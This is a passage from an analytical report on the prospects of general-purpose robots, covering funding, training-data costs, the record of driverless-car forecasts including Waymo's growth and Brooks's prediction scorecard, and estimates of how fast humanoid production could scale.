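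iRobot made the Roomba vacuum succeed by making it simpler. Rival machines mapped the room and cost more than ten times as much, while the first Roomba moved around at random and cost $199. iRobot went through 14 failed business models between 1990 and 2002, partly living on military contracts, and then sold a million Roombas in about two years. Money kept the company alive long enough to find the product, but spending more on a cleverer robot would probably have made things worse.

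Driverless cars are the clearest case of plentiful funding. By F-Prime's count, driverless car companies raised about $25 billion from 2021 to 2025, and Waymo raised another $16 billion in 2026. Waymo is still the only Western company with meaningful deployments.

### Was low funding a cause or a result?

Investors put little money into general-purpose robots before 2024, which seems a reasonable response to slow progress. Bosch and Amazon both launched home robots at around $1,000 that did a bit of everything, and both later withdrew them from general sale. Colossus reports that many start-ups in the field closed without finding a buyer.

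Investment in general-purpose robotics companies grew from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $6.1 billion in 2025, although robots were still earning very little. State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoids would tail off because they had few paying uses, but later said it was wrong to assume this would limit funding. Investors were mostly betting that what had worked for language would work for robots.

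The surge in robotics funding helps test whether a lack of money slowed progress, since much of the new money came for reasons outside robotics. Progress should accelerate if low funding had been holding it back, but not by much if low funding was only a result of slow progress. However, the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of better AI, which also helps robots directly. For example, coding agents now build simulated training tasks, and they would do so even if no one had funded a humanoid company.

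### Can money buy the missing data?

Much of the new money is going into data. Robots & Startups' *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A* reports that the Texas humanoid maker will spend part of the round on facilities for robot training and data collection. At the North American price, Physical Intelligence's $1 billion would buy about 3.4 million hours of teleoperation, more than 300 times as many as the company used to train π0.

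The money needed depends on how reliable a robot must be. In the earlier extrapolation from Xiaomi's results, 90% success in new places would take between 80,000 and 410,000 hours of handheld recordings, which would cost $2 million to $12 million at $30 an hour. Reaching 99% would take about 800 million hours and cost $24 billion, twice what humanoid start-ups have raised in 2026. These figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a shortage of money is not what has kept developers from reaching 90% in the past two years, though no robotics company could have afforded to reach 99% with this method.

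Before ALOHA appeared in 2023 and the UMI handheld gripper in 2024, a company that wanted a million hours of data would have had to pay for expensive robots and a great deal of teleoperation. Somebody had to invent the cheaper methods, and more spending does not bring proportionally more inventions. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. If touch needs such an idea, a billion dollars will mostly buy more recordings that lack touch data.

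Money can shorten the wait for an approach that works by paying more people to try more ideas, but it is much better at scaling up one that already exists. This suggests that underinvestment delayed robotics by a few years at most after 2023, when the field first had an approach worth scaling up, and explains little of the lag before then.

### What the 2026 money would have to produce

More robots would not be enough, because a company with a billion dollars can build thousands of humanoids whether or not they are useful. Hannover Messe cites a June assessment that the supply of humanoids already exceeds demand, and China warned in November 2025 of a bubble in humanoid robots. Valuations are no better as evidence of usefulness. Hannover Messe also reports, citing market observers rather than the companies, that Figure has 40 robots in commercial use at BMW at about $25 an hour. If each worked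 ten hours a day, five days a week, the fleet would earn about $2.6 million a year, while investors value Figure at $39 billion.

Rivière and Denain's levels are a better measure. In February 2026, only one of their eleven handling tasks was in production and none was in a pilot. Companies need time to hire people, collect data and train models, so the effects of the 2026 money should be visible by about the end of 2028. A reasonable threshold would be at least five of the eleven tasks in pilots or production by then, with customers paying and outside testers confirming that the systems work in places new to the robots. Progress at the pace of early 2026 would not be enough, because some improvement would have come without the new money.

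Two tests would help to separate money from the other explanations. The first is whether groups with small budgets keep pace with companies that have a hundred times as much. Tao and colleagues built a capable robot for under $15,000, and Ma and colleagues, most of them at universities, trained on 50,000 hours of video. If groups like these keep up, money is not limiting progress. The second is the share of frontier computing power that robot models use. If money was the limit, the best-funded companies should now train much larger models and push that share well above 1%. If data is the limit, the share should stay low until those companies have collected more.

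## What went wrong in earlier forecasts of autonomous machines?

The companies building driverless cars were well funded, and for a decade they predicted when the cars would arrive. Almost all of those dates have passed, so forecasters can check the predictions. This record is relevant to general-purpose robots partly because some of the same companies, including Tesla, now give dates for humanoids.

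### The dates and what happened

| Forecast | Made by | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 11-year-old will never need a driving test | Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | Late 2019 | No public driverless service anywhere in the US until October 2020 |
| Public rides in driverless cars, then mass production | Baidu, December 2015 | 2018 and 2020 | Limited testing in 2021 |
| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | 2021 | Lyft closed its self-driving project |
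| Private car ownership all but over in big US cities | John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | 2025 | Nothing close |
| Fully autonomous cars in ride services, in high volume | Ford, August 2016 | 2021 | None; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| 10 million self-driving cars on the road | Business Insider, 2015–16 | 2020 | Only cars that still needed a driver |
| 90% of miles in a Tesla driven autonomously | Elon Musk, September 2013 | 2016 | Driver assistance only |
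| Complete autonomy | Elon Musk, December 2015 | About the end of 2017 | Driver assistance only |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | Elon Musk, April 2019 | 2020 | None |
| Driverless Teslas giving paid rides | Elon Musk, October 2024 | 2025 | About 30 cars in Austin, with an employee in the front seat |

The remark by Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, was more a goal than a forecast. MyJoyOnline reports that he told a TED audience his eldest son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. His date came closest, because the first public service opened about a year after it, though only in part of the Phoenix area.

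Baidu's target dates for driverless cars slipped without anyone announcing a delay. In December 2015, it promised public rides within three years and mass production within five, according to Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015). Nine months later, its finance chief was still giving three- and five-year timelines, Fortune (2016) reported.

In *Lyft Co-Founder*, an essay on the future of transport, Zimmer predicted that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. Fortune (2016) also reported his claim about car ownership. Slides by Lyft's Emily Castor forecast a billion autonomous electric rides a year by 2025. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, is now the American leader and provides half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year.

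Ford described a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals (Los Angeles Times, *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead*, 2016). Its formal target was a high-volume "level 4" car, which needs no human backup within set limits on place and weather (The Machinist). By late 2019 the plan had shrunk to one area of a city and a capped top speed, and Ford's chief executive admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" (Autocar, *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*).

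The forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 depended on a loose definition. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, it included cars that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited help from the driver. It also assumed growth of 134% a year, which implies about 140,000 "self-driving" cars in 2015, when nobody sold a car that could do without a driver. Gizmodo Australia notes that Business Insider also expected truly driverless cars to debut in 2019.

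Musk's forecast horizon shrank from three years in 2013 to one year in 2019 and then stayed at one year. A forecast whose target date is pushed back every year gives little information about when the event will happen. Tesla also missed smaller and nearer targets. In October 2025 Musk announced 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and by November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60. He also wanted Tesla to be in six more cities by December, but according to Brooks it was operating in none of them.

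Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late. However, he holds the forecasts strictly to their original meaning, so he doesn't count a car as driverless if it sometimes gets help from a remote person.

### What Waymo did

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2015 | First ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel |
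| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
| End of 2025 | 5 cities |
| September 2026 | 15 cities |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week |

Waymo took five years to go from a single driverless ride to a small public service (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*), and another four and a half to reach 250,000 rides a week. It operated in 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

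Waymo now opens to the public faster in new cities. It took about six months to go from invited riders to anybody with the app in Dallas and Houston, according to its blog, but six weeks in San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

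Waymo's ridership has grown more slowly than enthusiasts expected. Between May 2023 and April 2025, weekly rides doubled about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that trend to a million rides a week by early 2026, but the next doubling took up to 19 months.

Waymo's freeway service has also had setbacks. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. That November, three cars drove into another closed work zone, and a day later one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

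### Why the dates were wrong

Good demonstrations came long before reliable services. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles through a desert, and the best entry managed about 7. A Stanford car won the next year, and in 2007 cars completed a 60-mile course that required them to obey traffic rules and merge, but the first public driverless service did not start until 2020. Videos are even weaker evidence than live demonstrations because they can be staged. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself, and a Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped to stage it and that the car had crashed.

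Each kind of unusual event on the road is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car driven far enough meets them often. Demonstrations mostly leave them out. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. In 2025 a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a lorry outside Brooks's house while the lorry's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road, and Brooks stood in its way each time.

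Companies and their audiences also overlooked remote helpers. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents who talk to riders, remote staff who tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers who go out to close doors that passengers left open, earning around $20 for a minor fix.

Brooks wrote that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles, but California's data suggest they step in much less often. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one every 200 miles, although the count may miss advice given to moving cars. If each stop took a helper five minutes, the stops would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day across the state, so remote help is probably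 a small cost on a normal day.

A company that plans for the average amount of human help its machines need will be short of helpers when many of them meet the same unusual event. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some cars asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

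Proving safety takes a long time even when the machine is good. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in the places where Waymo drives. To be 95% sure of beating that rate, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash (3 ÷ 0.21). Waymo's published comparison from 2024 covered 7.1 million miles. Ziv Binyamini, whose company sells a way to check such testing, told Autocar that developers "don't know when they're done" testing.

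Waymo now reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but more than human drivers had in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). The human benchmarks exclude freeways, so no one could have predicted the trouble on freeways from this record.

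Musk often said that the technology would be ready within a year or so and that the rest would be up to regulators, but some regulatory restrictions were responses to unsolved technical problems. California's freeway ban followed repeated failures on the road, and the state suspended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a car dragged a pedestrian. Permits also cause delays. Waymo's timetable had London opening in September 2026, and in mid-September it still had no permit.

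Many companies lost patience before the technology worked. Rinehart cites an estimate that the industry had invested at least $160 billion by late 2022. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft followed in 2021, Ford and Volkswagen stopped in 2022, and General Motors closed Cruise in 2024. Waymo survived because Google's parent company could afford to wait. Waymo's annualized revenue was only about $350 million around the end of 2025. In California, it now drives 47.9% of its miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier, and it has to pay for those miles too.

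Executives had good reasons to promise early dates anyway. People constantly called carmakers dinosaurs, and Max Warburton of Bernstein Research thought this had worn their leaders down. Tesla also sold a self-driving package partly on the prospect that customers' cars would one day earn money as taxis. An early date attracted money and attention immediately, and missing it several years later did little harm.

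### The last fraction of a percent

In January 2019 Musk said that Tesla needed 99.9999% reliability and would probably be safe enough by the end of the year, but progress up to 99% is a bad guide to progress beyond it.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have to see about 100 failures to learn enough to halve the failure rate, and that a robot starts out failing half the time. At a failure rate of 50%, 100 failures take 200 attempts. At 1% they take 10,000, and at 0.01% they take a million. The total number of attempts is then:

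attempts = 100 ÷ target failure rate − 200

The table assumes ten robots that each make 100 attempts a day.

| Success rate | Total attempts | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 1 |
| 99% | 9,800 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99,800 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 999,800 | 1,000 |

The robots reach 99% reliability in ten days and 99.99% after almost three years, so going from 99% to 99.99% takes 99% of the time. Someone who saw only the first ten days would expect perfection within a month. If the company doubled its fleet every year, the robots would reach 99.99% in about 18 months, and the improvement from 99% would still take 98% of that time. In practice, a company can seldom expand its fleet much until its robots are reliable.

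Real progress may well be slower. This calculation assumes that failures fall in inverse proportion to experience, a power law with an exponent of 1. Xu and colleagues found an exponent of 0.72 for their easiest peg-in-hole task, and at that rate a hundredfold cut in failures takes 600 times as much data, though their policies learned from demonstrations rather than from their own mistakes. Checking the result is also slow, because a tester needs 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

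Not every failure needs to be this rare. Waymo's crash rate and California mileage imply five to six injury crashes per million rides, but a car needs remote help about four times per 100 rides. Waymo can still sell the service because a stuck car usually stops safely and a person can sort out the problem cheaply. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how often a robot causes harm and how often it only needs help.

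### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is one of the few forecasters who publish dates and then score their own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For most, he gave a date before which he thought the event would not happen, and for a few he also gave a date by which it would. For others he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He leaves the predictions as he wrote them and colour-codes each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic when its date comes.

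| Event | Brooks's date (2018) | Status in his mid-2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct early |
| Taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one big US city | Not before 2032 | Still open, though Waymo offers something very similar |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct early |
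| Robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct early |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026, product not before 2030 | Open; no demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, by 2040 | Open |

In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had found them very pessimistic. For example, he thought electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. In his mid-2026 post he scored seven more predictions early, which left 19 open.

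His method makes a good score easier to get than it looks. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 counts as accurate even if it happens in 2060 or never. His predictions that something will happen by a certain date are a harder test, and he has done worse on them. He expected weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026 and now says they won't happen. He also says his prediction that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger.

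He also added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but not in the promised form. The taxi prediction in the second row of the table is in this category. Waymo offered such a service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, eight years before his date, but he does not count himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely. That is a fair reading of what companies had promised, though a passenger would probably say that the driverless taxi had arrived.

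In 2018, when Bitcoin traded at around $13,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject. He also did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which shows that complex hardware can spread quickly once it works. Its total launches rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later, or about 38% a year.

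In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects that humanoids' usable dexterity will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new mechanical designs. The dexterity prediction will be hard to score because he accepts that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He also wrote in January 2026 that humanoids had shown no practical work and that all plans to use them in homes relied on teleoperation, but Figure's humanoids have since done chores autonomously in unfamiliar homes.

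### Humanoid forecasts that are already due

Humanoid makers began setting targets more recently, but Tesla has already missed several. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, and that he was confident of several thousand. In March he told employees he hoped for about 5,000, followed by about 50,000 in 2026. In January 2026 he said Optimus was still in research and development and not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

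The 2026 target was almost certainly far out of reach as well. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count for the first half of the year, so all other companies together made roughly 1,250. Such counts may omit robots that Tesla keeps for itself, but tens of thousands would be hard to overlook.

Brooks shows a slide from a 1998 talk that made much the same case for humanoids as today's start-ups do. One humanoid company's chief executive now expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million machines, roughly 200 times the number of humanoids made worldwide so far. Several other founders played down the hype at an industry event in late 2025, and the head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed in the 1990s.

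### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Both optimists and sceptics have made wrong forecasts about driverless cars. At the end of 2019, Autocar suggested that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix, but people in San Francisco could hail one within five years. In March 2023, the research firm GlobalData thought fully self-driving vehicles might not be deployed in meaningful numbers until closer to 2035. Two months later, Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week.

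Even Brooks underestimated Waymo's pace in 2026. In January he expected it to double from five cities to ten, as it had promised, but it reached 15 by September. It would now have to grow a little more than threefold in 2027, rather than fivefold, to reach 50 cities. Brooks will probably still be right that it won't do so before 2028.

Forecasting errors seem to have followed the mood of the industry. The most extravagant promises date from 2015 to 2019, when investment was surging, and the most pessimistic estimates from 2019 to 2023, when companies were giving up. Waymo kept adding miles through both periods. A forecaster could have learned more from counts of driverless miles and rides than from either set of opinions.

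Some forecasts were about right. In 2017 Honda aimed to sell a car by 2020 that could drive itself in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over, and it missed that target by three months. McKinsey wrote the same year that level 4 cars would probably appear in specific areas within five years, but that validating them could take years because of uncommon situations. Both forecasts were for a narrow product in specified conditions. In robotics, the man who devised the household test with the key expected it to take longer than it did for a robot to turn the key.

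### How far the comparison holds

Driverless cars are an imperfect guide to general-purpose robots, and the differences point in both directions.

Robots' mistakes usually do less harm than a car's. A car has to keep up with traffic, and a crash can kill, but a slow robot may still be worth having, and one that drops a towel can pick it up again. Companies can therefore sell robots at a much earlier stage of development. One company that Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots to households, and a vacuum that gets stuck injures nobody. This advantage shrinks for heavier work, because a humanoid that could hurt someone by falling, or by lifting an elderly person badly, needs reliability closer to a car's.

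Homes are harder for autonomous machines than roads, which have lane markings, signs and laws that most drivers obey. Waymo also maps each area before starting service there. Homes have no comparable rules for where people leave things. Brooks thinks the homes in humanoid videos resemble film sets, with wide walkways and no people about. Developers of self-driving cars also started with a machine that already worked, whereas robots still have the gaps in hands, endurance and durability described in the previous sections.

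Robots also pose a different technical problem from driverless cars, because they have to touch things to do their jobs, while a car has to avoid touching anything but the road. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop and wait for help, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil may have no equally safe way to pause. Remote help is more intrusive in a bedroom than on a public street, because the helper can see inside.

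Driving is a single job, so experience from each mile helps with later ones, but a robot that has learned to make beds has learned little about cooking. General-purpose robots may therefore arrive as a series of separate products, each taking a long time to become reliable, unless skills transfer between tasks much better than they do now.

The comparison gives only a rough idea of timing. If Figure's home trial in September 2026 corresponds to Google's first driverless ride in 2015, a small public service would follow in about 2031, or in 2039 if the trial corresponds to the DARPA contest of 2007. The success rate of 56% makes the contest seem the closer match.

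## How fast could production grow once robots are useful?

Waymo took almost two years to grow from 10,000 rides a week to 250,000, although its cars already worked at the start. Robot makers would face a similar wait once their robots became useful, because they would still have to build more of them. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how long that would take, assuming that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, that demand was then almost unlimited, and that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers ran the expansion.

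### Production in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably an anomaly. Doubling production is easy when an industry makes a few hundred machines, but most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, and those customers could not use millions. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because many buyers use them for inspection and security.

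The starting figure is uncertain too. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to TechNode, while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. If shipments double every six months, that difference equals only about three months of growth, so it matters far less than whether the growth lasts.

Doubling every six months would give 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of more than 50,000, so the trend has nearly held. But growth seems to have slowed during the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports 16,000 robots for the third quarter, about 45% more than the average quarter in the first half, which implies doubling about every eight months. AgiBot's rate of production was almost flat. Its total output rose from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in the three months to late March, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot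 Output to Up 94% in 2026*, and it took until September to make the next 10,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026 (高, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). That is about twice Counterpoint's forecast of worldwide shipments. Either the ministry counts more kinds of machine as humanoids than Counterpoint does, or makers are building robots they have not yet sold.

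### How past demand shocks changed growth

Denain and Rivière first looked at cases where a sudden need forced industry to make more of a complex product. For each, they compared the yearly growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock. The last column below shows the ratio of the two factors.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Speed-up |
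|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers planes, tanks and shells. It leaves out the highest case, rubber, which started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. It also leaves out the lowest case, drones. Ukrainian workshops reached an output of more than 2 million drones a year without conventional factories.

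Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether these cases are too optimistic for robots. A wartime government can order a car company to make tanks, and robot makers would have no such help. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than any of these products did.

In their scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years, production would reach 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

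### What would run out first

Their second method is to work out what a factory owner with unlimited money would still have to wait for. The first wait is for the factory itself. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, although 10 to 12 is normal. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more. Converting an old plant is quicker. Ford refitted its Louisville plant for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

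One estimate of the floor space needed starts from Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but currently makes 150 to 500. If the factory reached 60% of its target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that a car plant makes. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

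The staffing figure may be low. Agility plans to employ 500 people, and at the same output per worker, making 10 million robots a year would take around 800,000. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the newsletter Evidence Engineering, puts assembly at 40 to 60 hours per robot, which works out to 200,000 to 300,000 full-time workers for the same output. Carmakers and their suppliers already employ millions, so neither number rules out the expansion, but training that many people would slow it down.

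The supply of parts is the tighter limit. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so there would be enough for 500,000 robots a year. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, would also allow 500,000. Strain-wave reducers would allow 1 million, torque sensors and precise position sensors 1.25 million, and roller screws 1.5 million. These figures assume that nobody else buys the parts, but makers of industrial arms also need reducers.

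Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances in micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

Combining the limits on factories and parts gives these yearly rates of production for the end of 2030:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go unusually well |
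|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The first range for humanoids is cautious. Going from 200,000 to 3 million in three years means growing about 2.5-fold a year, the same pace Denain and Rivière assume before the shock. Production growth would not speed up despite the jump in demand, because much of 2028 would go into building factories. The plausible range requires production to grow 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year.

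General-purpose robots don't need legs, so robots with two arms on a wheeled base could add to these totals. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of mature types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months after the shock. As an illustration, if arm production grew at that rate, it would reach 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030. That is enough for about 1.6 to 4 million two-armed robots a year, though these would compete with humanoids for reducers.

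### What companies have started to build

| Maker and site | Planned humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Tesla, California | 1,000,000 |
| Unitree, China | 75,000 |
| Hyundai, Georgia (US) | 30,000 |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10,000 |
| Leju, Foshan | 10,000 |
| Agility, Oregon | 10,000 |

The Tesla and Hyundai figures come from *Humanoid Robotics*, by the investor newsletter Calypso Research. Without Tesla, these plans total 135,000 robots a year, and AgiBot makes about 20,000 a year at its current pace. Denain and Rivière's figure of 200,000 for the end of 2027 is therefore achievable if the factories run near capacity, though Agility's output suggests they may not. Tesla's target alone is twice what today's reducer supply could support.

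Chinese plants now open at the speed the study expected. UBTECH's factory, which started production on 12 September, can finish a robot every ten minutes (Gasgoo, *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes*, 2026). At that rate, it could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. With longer hours, it could make several times as many if it had the parts and the buyers. Production of simpler consumer robots is growing even faster. PrimeBOT went from 5,000 personal robots to 10,000 in two weeks this autumn (Zhang, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, 2026). By contrast, the German company Agile Robots plans to make only 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027 (TechNode, *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership*, 2026).

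Reducer supply is growing at about the study's baseline pace. Revenue at Leaderdrive, a Chinese reducer maker, grew 38.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*. Four years at that rate would multiply revenue by 3.7, and unit sales have probably grown faster because prices are falling. A tenfold increase in four years would require growth of 78% a year.

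How quickly suppliers could react to a shock is less certain. Evidence Engineering says that new gearbox capacity takes 24 to 36 months. If so, capacity ordered at the start of 2028 would arrive during 2030, and production could not reach 5 million humanoids a year unless suppliers had expanded beforehand. But the same newsletter predicts a severe shortage at 100,000 humanoids a year, a fifth of Denain and Rivière's ceiling, so its view of supply may be too pessimistic. Calypso Research calculates that even in its optimistic case, humanoid makers will use only about 40% of the world's strain-wave capacity in the near term.

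### Hands, magnets and trade

Denain and Rivière's calculation assumes a robot with simple hands. They estimate that dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. The Japanese reducer maker Harmonic Drive Systems gives a typical count of about 12 geared joints for two arms, at least 8 for the legs and about 15 for one five-fingered hand, according to *Harmonic Drive Systems*, an article in the newsletter Humanoid Alpha. Two such hands would raise the total from about 20 to about 50. If all 30 extra joints used strain-wave reducers, today's output would be enough for fewer than 300,000 humanoids instead of a million. Finger gears are also much smaller than other joint gears, so existing production lines may not suit them. However, warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, so the first millions of robots could do without such hands.

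Sources disagree about how much robot designs have already changed. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, while McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together, plus 28 in the body.

Robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and China can restrict most of the supply. In spring 2025 Musk said that China's export controls were holding up Optimus. China later suspended the controls temporarily. Engineers know how to make magnets with 50 to 70% less of the scarcest metals, and appliance makers hold many patents on motors that need no rare earths, but Evidence Engineering found no humanoid company among the leading filers of patents on reducing rare-earth use. New controls would hurt Western makers most. Western makers also take longer to build factories, so most of the extra robots after a shock would probably come from China, which made about 90% of the world's humanoids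 in 2025, according to the Berlin research institute MERICS.

### Robots that build robots

Useful robots could help make more robots. Denain and Rivière mostly set this aside because it would matter only after the first few waves of production. Assembly would benefit early. If a humanoid takes a person 50 hours to assemble, a robot working 6,000 hours a year at half human speed would assemble 60 a year, so about 170,000 robots could assemble 10 million a year. According to MERICS, UBTECH's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are about half as efficient as people. But assembling a humanoid involves threading cables through joints and aligning parts precisely, the kind of work robots are worst at.

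Extra labour would speed up reducer production less, because suppliers also need specialised machines and must pass long approval tests. Reducer supply is the weak point in a much faster estimate by Todd (2025). *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that the world could make a billion humanoids a year within about five years by converting car factories, since the robots would need a similar weight of material to the cars. At 22 reducers per robot, as in Denain and Rivière's design, that would take 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times the roughly 17 million of the three types that factories make now. A commenter in the forum thread *Once robots can do physical jobs* expects the same output within about a year of superintelligent AI, arguing that SpaceX already moves perhaps five times faster than its rival Blue Origin despite similar bottlenecks. Denain and Rivière's ranges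 don't apply to that case, because they assume human managers.

### How quickly buyers could use the robots

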